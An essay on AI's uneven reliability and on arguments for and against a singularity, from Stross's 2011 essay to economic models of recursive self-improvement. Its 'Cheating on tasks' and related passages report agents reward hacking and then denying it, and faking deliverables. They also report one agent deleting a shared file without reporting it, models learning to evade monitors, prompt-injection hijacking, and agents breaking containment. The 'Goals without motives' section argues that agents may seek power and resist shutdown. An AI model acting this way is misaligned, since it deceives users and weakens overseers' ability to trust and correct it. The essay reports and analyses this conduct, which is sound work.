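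In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a Lean version of the hypothesis's more general form.

djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples, single cases that disprove a conjecture, made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade. This doesn't support the suspicion a sceptic might have that AI mostly finds counterexamples because it can try many cases quickly.

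But AI's record in mathematics is patchy. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

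A 9% success rate is astonishing for problems that had defeated professional mathematicians, though it would be terrible in a job like plumbing. A model that fails nine times out of ten is still extremely useful if its failures are easy to discard. In mathematics they are, because a failed attempt uses only some computing time and mathematicians can tell a good proof from a bad one, often automatically. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

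### Paid freelance work

In most jobs, the failures are much harder to throw away. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Mantas Mazeika, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, recalled in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that basically everything in those results was complete garbage. A year later, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic did passable work about a fifth of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

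This is very fast progress, but the best agent still fails on most of the projects. Whether a client should use it depends on the cost of trying it and checking its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project and an agent attempts it for $20. Suppose also that the client inspects the agent's work, always spots a failure, and then pays the freelancer to do the project. The expected cost of trying the agent first is $20, plus the cost of the inspection, plus $500 times the chance of failure.

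| Agent's success rate | Expected cost if inspection costs $50 | Expected cost if inspection costs $250 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $558 | $758 |
| 21% | $465 | $665 |
| 41.3% | $364 | $564 |

With a cheap inspection, using the agent lost money in October 2025 but saved money a year later. If the inspection costs half as much as the project, an agent has to succeed more than 54% of the time to save money, so even the one that succeeds 41.3% of the time is a worse deal than going straight to the freelancer.

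A client could also skip the inspection, pay $20, and use the work as delivered. Three in five projects would then be substandard, and the client's customers would discover the problems. The agent's ability is the same in both cases, but it becomes half-baked AI in Stross's sense only when the client uses its work unchecked.

Agents can also make the inspection harder. Mazeika told IT Brew that his team first noticed agents cheating on this index. A project might call for a three-dimensional model of an object, and an agent would use an image generator to fake a picture of one. A client who glanced at the picture might well accept it.

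### Questions that people find easy

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed Humanity's First Exam to measure what AI can do reliably, rather than the hardest thing it can sometimes do. They started with popular posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They used these and other sources to assemble a pilot set of 500 questions, sorted the questions by narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule, and then wrote new questions for each skill.

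*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam of 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants that differ in wording, objects or layout. To be included, a question had to be simple, answerable without expert knowledge, and so easy that failing it would make a leading model look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

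Kelly and colleagues gave the exam to 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, and with four tries at each question they could solve every family. But the same five passed only 85.8% of the families on average when they had to get all four variants right on every try. GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, was the most consistent at 92.4%, according to Faisal. Some of the smaller, faster models did far worse, and one passed only 18.6%.

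Each family has four variants of a question, and four tries at each make sixteen answers. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all sixteen right in 0.97^16, or about 61%, of the families. The best models get all sixteen right in far more families than this, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a few of them. They are uneven as well as unreliable, because they are dependable on most kinds of easy question but not all.

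The tasks on which models are unreliable are mostly visual. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of the wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Since 58% of the questions include a picture, many visual mistakes were to be expected, but not quite this many. Reasoning for longer before answering often lets models correct themselves on text questions, but Kelly and colleagues found that it helps far less with pictures.

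The exam overstates how often models fail in daily life, because its questions were developed from ones that some model had already gotten wrong. Its standard for success is also strict. The designers chose tasks that most people can do, but many people would make at least one mistake if they had to do sixteen of them.

Even so, Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail at most jobs with many steps. If every step must be right and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, it will fail at most jobs of 23 steps or more, since 0.97^23 is just under one half. This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects its own mistakes, though good agents often do. A programming agent can run its code, get an error message and try again, but an agent that miscounts the boxes in a photograph of a warehouse gets no error message.

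### Cheating on tasks

An agent can also fail at a job it is able to do, because it has found an easier way to look successful. Researchers call this reward hacking. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models were exploiting bugs in its scoring programs to get impossibly high scores. They did this even though they showed awareness that users would object, and they disavowed cheating when asked.

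The habit of cheating comes from training. The security company Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, explains that a developer who rewards a model for passing a check may teach it to pass the check without doing the work. A more capable model might find more ways to cheat, so making models more capable won't solve the problem by itself.

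In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of how models behave in its safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test for cheating, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments and repeats every variant five times. One agent, assigned to free up space in file storage shared by several teams, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

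The models cheated at very different rates. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With so few scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% may not mean much, but the difference between either of them and 62.8% does. All these models were available at the same time, so someone buying "AI" could get any of them.

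The figures depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a rival test from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of any model at 11%, while Grok had 78% and Gemini and DeepSeek each had 75%, according to IT Brew. Roughly the same companies' models cheat most on both tests, but at different rates. A good result on one kind of safety test does not guarantee a good result on another. Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in its input. These attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL but only 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although another Google model had the worst cheating rate on Fakti.bg's list.

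Gray Swan thinks companies should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances a day to cheat. If an agent has fifty, and they resemble the ones in the test, a rate of 0.8% means about one dishonest act every two and a half days, and a rate of 62.8% means about 31 a day. The low figure could also understate the cheating. Mazeika told IT Brew that training can teach models to evade monitors, and a model that hides its cheating will look more honest than it is.

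Two companies have eliminated most of their models' cheating, which is encouraging. Cheating seems to depend a good deal on how a company trains its models, so companies with high rates could presumably copy those with low rates.

### Whether the gaps are closing

The best reason to think that half-baked AI is a passing stage is the fast rise in scores on fixed tasks. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in about a year. Google already needs new questions for Humanity's First Exam because AI keeps improving, and is running a public contest with $50,000 in prizes to find everyday questions that models still get wrong.

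Verdicts on AI can go out of date quickly, as Knuth saw in a small way. In May 2023, a month after his experiment, he asked Wolfram how to write a certain function in Mathematica's programming language. Wolfram gave the question to GPT-4, a stronger model than the one the student had used, and Knuth judged its answer the best possible.

Others expect the gaps to persist wherever a computer cannot check the results. IT Brew attributes many of AI's recent gains in reasoning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades each attempt, and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. This works well for proofs and code, but nobody can write a program that reliably grades how charming a logo is or how wise advice is. If progress depends on automatic grading, AI could become superhuman at mathematics while remaining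 mediocre at most of the work people do for a living.

Automatic marking would explain the mathematics results, but it fits the others badly. The Remote Labor Index needs human judges, yet its scores have risen very fast. The answers in Humanity's First Exam are short and easy for a computer to mark (the one about the neon sign is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue"), but the best models still make mistakes on them. Automatic marking is therefore only part of why AI is uneven, and the weakness with pictures must have some other cause.

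Checking matters more once people are using the model. A mathematician can run a hundred attempted proofs through Lean and keep the one that works. But someone who asks AI to summarise a contract has to read the contract to be sure the summary is right, and by then they hardly need the summary. For work like this, AI has to be reliable enough that people can safely skip the check, as they do with a pocket calculator. For an agent to get through 100 steps without a mistake 99% of the time, it would have to be right on 99.99% of the steps. An agent that is right on 97% of steps would have to cut its error rate three-hundredfold to reach that. An agent that catches its own mistakes could be less accurate on each step. But this kind of reliability is a long way off, even for models that can prove famous conjectures, and until it arrives a lot of AI in use will be half-baked.

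AI might still feel unfinished as it steadily improves, because people will give better models harder work. An office that trusted AI with letters will move on to contracts, and then to negotiations. If people raise the difficulty as fast as the models improve, the share of jobs that go wrong could stay the same for decades. That world would resemble the one Stross describes, but it isn't an alternative to a singularity, because the models in it keep improving. Half-baked AI would take the place of a singularity only if models stopped improving on fixed tasks before they could take over AI research. The Remote Labor Index showed no sign of this in November 2026.

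## Stross's arguments against a singularity

Even if AI can keep improving, a singularity might never arrive because nobody wants to build the kind of machine that could start one. Stross made roughly this argument on his blog on 22 June 2011. His short answer to readers of *Accelerando* who thought he believed in the singularity was "Santa Claus doesn't exist." CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces the essay and his long argument with readers below it.

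In his long answer, Stross says he cannot prove that a hard takeoff won't happen, because he would have to prove that something very complicated, which nobody has really tried, is impossible. He can only guess at the odds, and he thinks "the prospects aren't good". In the comments he conceded that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". He was just tired of enthusiasts who wanted to know how soon they could leave their bodies behind.

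Stross concludes that it is unwise to live on the assumption that any of this will arrive in his lifetime. Someone who gives a singularity a one-in-three chance this century could agree. The essay's case that the odds are low therefore depends on its three arguments, and only the first is about AI.

### Why nobody would want the machine

Stross assumes, following Vinge, that people would have to build human-equivalent AI before they could reach superintelligence. He thinks they are unlikely ever to build it. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and it survived only because it helped our ancestors survive. Intelligence of that kind is of little use in a machine, or to the people who pay for the machine to do work. They will want it to understand what people need, but they will leave out the need for sleep, laziness, unstable emotions and motives of its own. For example, Stross does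 not want his car to argue about where to go, or his robot housekeeper to spend all its time watching sport on television.

Stross also saw an ethical obstacle. If a program is conscious, switching it off might be murder. Improving it as programmers sometimes improve software, by making many variants and deleting all but the best, might amount to genocide. He thought societies might therefore restrict research on conscious programs as tightly as they restrict destructive research on human embryos.

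But "human-equivalent" can mean either a machine that can do what people do or a machine with a mind like a person's. Superintelligence requires only the abilities. Stross's reasons, such as those about sleep and moods, count only against copying the mind. One of his readers made a similar point, commenting that he had discussed only AI based on a human template, not self-improving AI in general.

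In an email to a reader that month, Stross compared asking about human-level AI to asking in 1901 whether anyone would develop an ornithopter, or flapping-wing aircraft, that would eventually lay eggs. The comparison hurts his case, because aeroplanes cross oceans even though nobody ever built one that lays eggs. The singularity advocate Michael Anissimov similarly asked whether engineers had needed to copy a bird to achieve flight, in a reply to Alex Knapp, who had discussed the essay in *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011).

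Stross may still be right that no machine will match people at everything for a long time. When the same reader asked what would make him expect human-level AI within five years, one of his answers was a household robot that could clean a toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans. If he saw one, he would start "stocking up on canned goods and ammunition". He was right that chores people find trivial can be very hard for machines, which fits the trouble that even the best models have with pictures. But an AI could design a better AI without being able to hem jeans. With abilities this uneven, it might overtake the best human researchers without ever reaching a stage that anyone would call human-equivalent.

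### A few willing builders

A reader signing as Simon objected to any argument of the form "Nobody will want to build an X", especially when X sounds really cool. He said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could, "and damn the consequences".

A lack of demand offers some protection while the machine is too expensive for all but a few groups to build, but almost none once it is cheap. Suppose each group that could build it has a 1% chance of wanting to, independently of the others. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one wants to is just under 10%, but with a thousand it is more than 99.99%.

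Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which would help Stross's argument if those companies were reluctant to build self-improving AI. Naam's essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which first ran on Stross's blog, also said that very little work on "strong" AI was happening because incentives were lacking. This is no longer true. OpenAI and Anthropic want to build self-improving AI, and the writer Alberto Romero, in an article excerpted in *August 2026 AI links* (2026), describes them as betting everything on coding agents that can program better AI.

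Stross was largely right that customers want AI to do work rather than keep them company. But a business that wants its letters written, its accounts checked and its software repaired can buy either a separate program for each job or one that does them all. If the general program is cheaper or better, AI companies have a reason to keep making AI more general, even though no customer asked for an AGI.

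The ethical obstacle would stop research only if people believed that the machines were conscious. One commenter imagined a company boss dismissing the question by citing a dozen studies proving that the company's AI was not conscious. Stross now sees no reason to think language models are sentient, so in his view the obstacle he described in 2011 does not apply to them. Governments may restrict AI for a different reason, which is that it is dangerous.

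### Goals without motives

Stross described a way to make a capable AI with no motives of its own. Karl Schroeder, another science fiction writer, had suggested the idea, and Stross used it in his novel *Rule 34*. Some people with brain damage feel that their self is in an object outside their body. If a sense of self can move like this, engineers might build an AI whose sense of self is centred on the person it looks after. It would perceive that person's needs as its own. Stross thought such an AI was no more likely to turn itself into something cleverer, with different motives, than your right hand is to "grow a motorcycle" and ride off without you.

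This is an ingenious answer to the fear that a machine will rebel, but an intelligence explosion does not require a rebellion. If the person the AI looks after runs an AI company and needs a better AI more than anything else, a perfectly devoted machine would start building one. If its successor were just as devoted, it would do the same. Good's mechanism requires machines skilled at research, and they could do all of that research on request.

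Engineers will also find it harder to leave out goals than to leave out laziness or bad moods. A spelling checker marks a word and stops, so it has no real goals. But an agent that has to keep a website running needs some representation of success and a tendency to keep trying until it succeeds. In practice, this is a goal, whether or not the agent feels anything.

Other aims can follow from the first. The agent will probably keep the site up more reliably if it has more computing power and access to more accounts, and it can't do the job once somebody has shut it down. So it could have reasons to seek power and resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it those aims. Its owners can reduce the danger with narrow permissions and a time limit, but these also make the agent less useful for long jobs, the ones people would most like to hand over.

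The economist Brad DeLong argues that the drive toward a goal comes from outside the model. In remarks quoted in *August 2026 AI links*, he calls language models "autocomplete on steroids" and says there was no mind behind the break-in at Hugging Face. He describes millions of blind attempts directed by a harness, the software around a model that keeps it working toward an objective. He may be right, but if a harness can make a program without motives break into other people's computers, leaving out the motives is not much of a safeguard.

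One of Stross's readers guessed in 2011 that people would develop superintelligent AI without consciousness. Stross's first argument gives no reason to think they can't.

### Uploading and simulation

Stross's second argument is about uploading. He does not think it is obviously impossible, but he expects it to conflict with religion, because if a dead woman's mind keeps running in a computer, believers must decide what happened to her soul. He predicts "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading becomes widespread. Several readers, including at least one Christian, replied that theologians would find an answer. They argued that the soul either goes with the mind or does not, and that an omnipotent God could reach it in a computer as easily as in a body.

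Stross also doubts that people would do well as uploads. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared a human mind among native software to a person in a deep-sea diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Our minds evolved in bodies and among other living things, so Stross suspects the hardest part to upload would be the body and its interactions with its surroundings, rather than the mind.

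Even if Stross was right about uploading, AI could still improve itself, because a machine that designs better machines does not need an uploaded human mind. Uploading would at most be another route to a singularity. One reader pointed out that uploaded people might run much faster than real time. At a hundred times normal speed, a researcher would do a year's thinking in under four days. Stross answered that chips were close to their limits, since no circuit can be narrower than an atom. Another reader replied that computers could use more processors at once, and companies now train AI on thousands of chips together.

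His third argument is about whether we already live in a computer simulation. Bostrom has argued that if advanced civilisations run enough simulations of their ancestors, most people with lives like ours are simulated. Stross says that nobody inside a simulation could test this. He also doubts that anyone able to run one would bother with ancestors as primitive as us. The economist Robin Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the number of descendants matters as well as the fraction who would be interested. For example, if there were 10^18 descendants and one in a million simulated a single ancestor, there would be 10^12 simulated people, about ten times the number of real people who have lived so far.

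Whether we live in a simulation makes no difference to AI. If we do, chips still behave as we observe them to behave, and people can measure how fast AI improves in the same way. Stross probably brought up simulation because the enthusiasts who pestered him tended to believe in it along with AI and uploading.

Hanson found the whole essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He had just published his own case against a runaway explosion, which Stross had recommended to his readers, so he was not defending the singularity. He complained that Stross never got to the key questions, such as when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, and whether the growth will be concentrated in one place. The complaint is fair because, as Hanson says, most thoughtful believers would probably agree that people will try to design helpful machines without human failings.

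### The serving hand in 2026

Stross's forecast has held up better than his arguments. He expected "increasingly solicitous machines defining our environment", with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and no takeoff, hard or slow. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) highlighted this passage on the day the essay appeared.

Stross's description, written eleven years before ChatGPT, fits today's assistants well. He said people wanted computers that understand language and take hints, so that nobody has to spell out every instruction. Chatbots do this, and "solicitous" is a good word for programs that apologise at the slightest complaint and end their replies by offering more help.

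In August 2026 Stross published a blog post about why he does not use AI in his writing. Antipov (2026), in *Скальци и Джордж Мартин объявили войну Майкрософт и Гугл*, a Russian news report on the post, describes the one kind of AI Stross would accept, which is almost exactly the serving hand of 2011. It would read a manuscript, make a timeline of its scenes, note where each character appears, and make a heat map of the names. It would run on the author's own computer and send nothing to any company. Like a spelling checker, it would find information and help the author decide, without doing the creative work.

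Stross's forecast fits badly with agents that pursue tasks past their instructions. Such behaviour is common enough that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of possibly problematic incidents, according to an Axios report cited in *Is This the Singularity?*. These agents were not commanding brains, since people had set their tasks, but Stross did not have in mind servants that would use unauthorised means to complete a task either. He thought that people would be at risk of disaster only "if we harbour self-destructive impulses". But an agent can do serious damage even when everyone means well, if somebody words a task carelessly.

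Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier, sceptics in computer science used to say there would be plenty of warning before AI took over the world. The time to panic would be when agents were breaking out of containment and hacking websites, and AI was solving major problems in mathematics. Both had happened by September 2026, and Aaronson is impatient with people who now ask for a further sign. Sceptics who said they would reconsider at this point should do so, although these events do not prove that a singularity is under way. Stross's essay contains no such test, so nobody can accuse him of changing his criteria, but it is also hard to say what would prove his forecast wrong.

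The "serving hand" forecast also describes who gives the orders, whereas a singularity depends on what machines can do. AI worked on the great open problems of mathematics because people told it to, and an AI could obey every instruction and still be superintelligent. The forecast could therefore be accurate and a singularity could still occur.

### Word association and new theorems

In a passage of the August post about whether language models are sentient, Stross called them "word-association mechanisms with no embodiment", which have no way to connect the text they handle with anything in the real world. He thinks people are easily fooled into thinking the models are sentient, because we evolved to look for intentions behind what we see. Someone who finds lion droppings and notices that the gazelles have gone should assume there are lions nearby. In the same way, people who read text expect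 a mind behind it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who invented the early chatbot ELIZA, noticed this in the 1960s.

Stross has personal reasons to dislike the technology. He is one of the writers covered by Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, and bots collecting text from his blog sometimes overload its old server, as Antipov reports. Stross compared AI companies' business to selling people their own stolen property. These grievances are serious, but they aren't evidence for or against the accuracy of his description of the models.

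The mathematics of 2026 bears on Stross's phrase "word association", but not on his views about sentience or bodies. A proof cannot show that a model is sentient, and thinking about prime numbers does not require a body. If by "word association" Stross means only that a model works with statistical relations it has learned from text, he may be right. But then word association is enough to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, and the phrase no longer implies that the models are weak.

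If Stross means that a model can only repeat or rearrange what people have already said, he is wrong. DeLong takes this view when he writes that models estimate "what tends to get said next" and are not working on a problem. But when a model's proof uses a completely new construction, nobody has written the next line before. The proof checker Lean also rejects bad arguments, however fluent they are.

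Stewartson (2026), in *Mathocalypse*, attributes the results to brute force, with thousands of chatbots trying combinations of existing mathematics until one passes every check. The models do make many attempts, but a blind search would never find a long proof. A proof with 100 steps and ten options at each step has 10^100 possible sequences, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The models must be good at picking out promising steps, which people call insight when a mathematician does it. They may lack this insight in other fields, because AI's ability depends heavily on how easily answers can be checked, as Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* also points out.

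Hassabis seems to share some of Stross's doubts about language. In an excerpt in *August 2026 AI links*, Romero theorizes that Hassabis expects language-based agents to stay uneven and unreliable even if they learn to improve themselves. Hassabis therefore thinks that AGI also needs "world models", AI that can understand and simulate how the real world behaves. Stross dismisses language models because they lack embodiment, whereas Hassabis is trying to build the missing part.

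Whether this lack would delay an intelligence explosion depends on what AI research involves. Much of it is writing code, doing mathematics and running experiments on computers, and a machine could do all of that without knowing anything about lions.

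## The argument that AI will keep speeding up its own improvement

Even if AI can do most of the work of AI research, an intelligence explosion follows only if each new model improves on the last by enough that the next one arrives sooner. I. J. Good assumed this would happen in his 1965 argument. David Chalmers later split Good's reasoning into premises that people can dispute one at a time, and economists have expressed the hardest premise as a single number.

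### Good's argument in steps

Good went straight from a machine that designs better machines than people can to an explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the missing steps. Slightly simplified, his argument runs:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, somebody will extend it into AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
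3. Each generation of such AI can build a significantly more intelligent one, and enough generations add up to superintelligence.
4. Nothing defeats the process. No disaster, shortage, ban or loss of interest stops people and machines from using these abilities.

The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence. Chalmers adds the last condition to each of the others with the phrase "absent defeaters", but it is easier to examine separately.

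He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, so his conclusion could come true too slowly to be called an explosion. He also describes a faster version, the "speed explosion", an idea from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and then AI running on those computers takes over the designing. Once speed has doubled, the designers think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, then six months, then three. All the doublings together take four years. The designers don't need to become more intelligent, because they speed up with the computers they run on.

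### The premises one at a time

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a biological machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who know what they are aiming for should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers reply that a copy of the brain would lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers answers that he measures intelligence only by what a system does. Others say the brain does something no ordinary computer can, and he replies that human-level AI need not run on one.

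In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. Few people now think such AI is impossible in principle. Some still object that AI is too uneven for "human-level" to mean much, and Chalmers has a good answer. His argument works for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. If better programmers build AI that programs better still, programming ability can explode even if no one has defined intelligence. But only programming and whatever improves along with it would explode, and Chalmers doubts that wisdom would keep up.

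Whether human-level AI leads to superhuman AI depends on how people build it. Chalmers notes that the usual way to create human-level intelligence, having children, gets no better with practice. An accurate copy of a brain would also be no cleverer than the original. But companies today build AI with machine learning, and they can improve the learning procedure or train for longer. It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were close to the highest level possible, and this is hard to believe after a year in which AI proved theorems that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

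Most of the dispute is about whether each generation of AI can build a significantly better one. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and calls this the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains start at 10% and halve each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both series start with a 10% gain, so nobody could tell them apart after one generation.

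Chalmers thinks the gains would last. He says that even a small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seems to be the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, because some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but designed no computers. Both objections are right, but they show only that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false.

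Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was that people or machines would choose not to continue. He discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the American government would not prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. That prediction has held up fairly well. The other danger is a shortage of some resource, which Chalmers admits stops most feedback loops in nature.

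### A model of the loop

Whether improvements keep coming faster depends on whether the extra research from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

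Suppose two AI researchers each write one paper a month, and doubling their number takes six papers. They finish in three months. If the next doubling takes 18 papers, the four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If it takes only nine papers, they need two and a quarter months, and if each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a year. Progress speeds up if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, and slows down if it more than doubles.

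Economists write this as an equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Write S for the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and R for research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers tend to duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If people do the research and their number stays the same, growth slows as S rises. To keep it steady, companies have to keep hiring.

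If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. Absorbing the proportion into c gives

growth rate of S = c · S^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, software grows faster the better it gets, and the equation predicts that it reaches infinity at a finite date. When λ is smaller, growth slows down. This is usually expressed as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and self-improvement accelerates when it is above 1.

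If β = 1 and the first doubling lasts 12 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long for r = 1.2 and 1.23 times as long for r = 0.7.

| Doubling | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Tenth | 78 | 12 | 3.4 |
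| All ten together | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

With r = 1.2, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 12/(1 − 0.87) months, or about 7.7 years. Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement, so a fairly small difference in r can determine whether that improvement takes under six years or thirty.

The pace also depends on where the process starts and on the exponents. Eth and Davidson set λ at 1, so with r = 0.7 each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. They also assume that the first doubling takes only a month, because a company with enough chips to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows down, software still gets about 30 times better in the first year. So even with r below 1, which rules out a runaway, that year could be very disruptive.

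### Estimates of r

Estimating r doesn't require automated researchers, because the calculation is the same whoever does the research. If software efficiency doubled three times while total research effort doubled twice, r was 1.5. The table shows Eth and Davidson's central figures for five fields, from work by the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
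| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its uncertainty range is 0.8 to 2.4. They also mention an unpublished Epoch analysis suggesting a value at least as high for language models. For algorithms in general they get about 4, by dividing the typical improvement of 28% a year by the growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computing degrees. They advise being especially cautious about that figure, and they are right, because most programmers do not invent algorithms.

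Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r because efficiency measures miss improvements that let AI do something new, as well as gains made after the main training, such as better instructions and tools. Accounting for each might double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a runaway on a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers also had more chips every year. They conclude that a software-only explosion is "at least decently likely" once AI can do all of AI research, though nobody can be confident either way.

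The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests less on measurement than its decimals suggest. The number of researchers is a crude measure of effort, since a field that doubles in size may not double its talent. The studies mostly track the compute needed to *train* an AI model, whereas the model of the loop is about the compute needed to run one. The doublings and the reduction for chips are judgements, and together they change r by more than the difference between a fizzle and an explosion. A later paper by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models the initial jump in speed more carefully, but both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

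A more basic complaint is that the model treats researchers as interchangeable. If doubling their number is as good as doubling their ability, enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible, and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per chip on those tasks. If crowds of mediocre researchers achieve little, making today's AI more efficient will not start runaway improvement. But a model with slightly better judgement might then contribute more than a million extra copies, and r estimated from efficiency would be too low.

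### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth would stay fast for long. One is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and it is an extraordinary claim that AI will surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. This is a fair starting point, but software efficiency has grown quickly for years. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by two thirds every year. At that pace, it would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years without any runaway growth. Thorstad's objection therefore applies to forecasts of a thousandfold gain in intelligence, but not to forecasts of the same gain in efficiency.

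His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy ones go first and the rest take longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Having AI do the research doesn't help, because the easy ideas get used up no matter who is looking for them.

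The semiconductor example is weaker evidence against a runaway than it looks. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about every two years, or about 21 times. To keep this up while productivity fell eighteenfold, the industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. That makes r about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in the long run and 5 for recent AI chips, which they think may be somewhat too high. Ideas for chips did get much harder to find, but they would have had to get harder still to prevent a runaway if chips had been doing the research. The model already includes diminishing returns as β, so their existence alone does not show that they are strong enough to prevent one.

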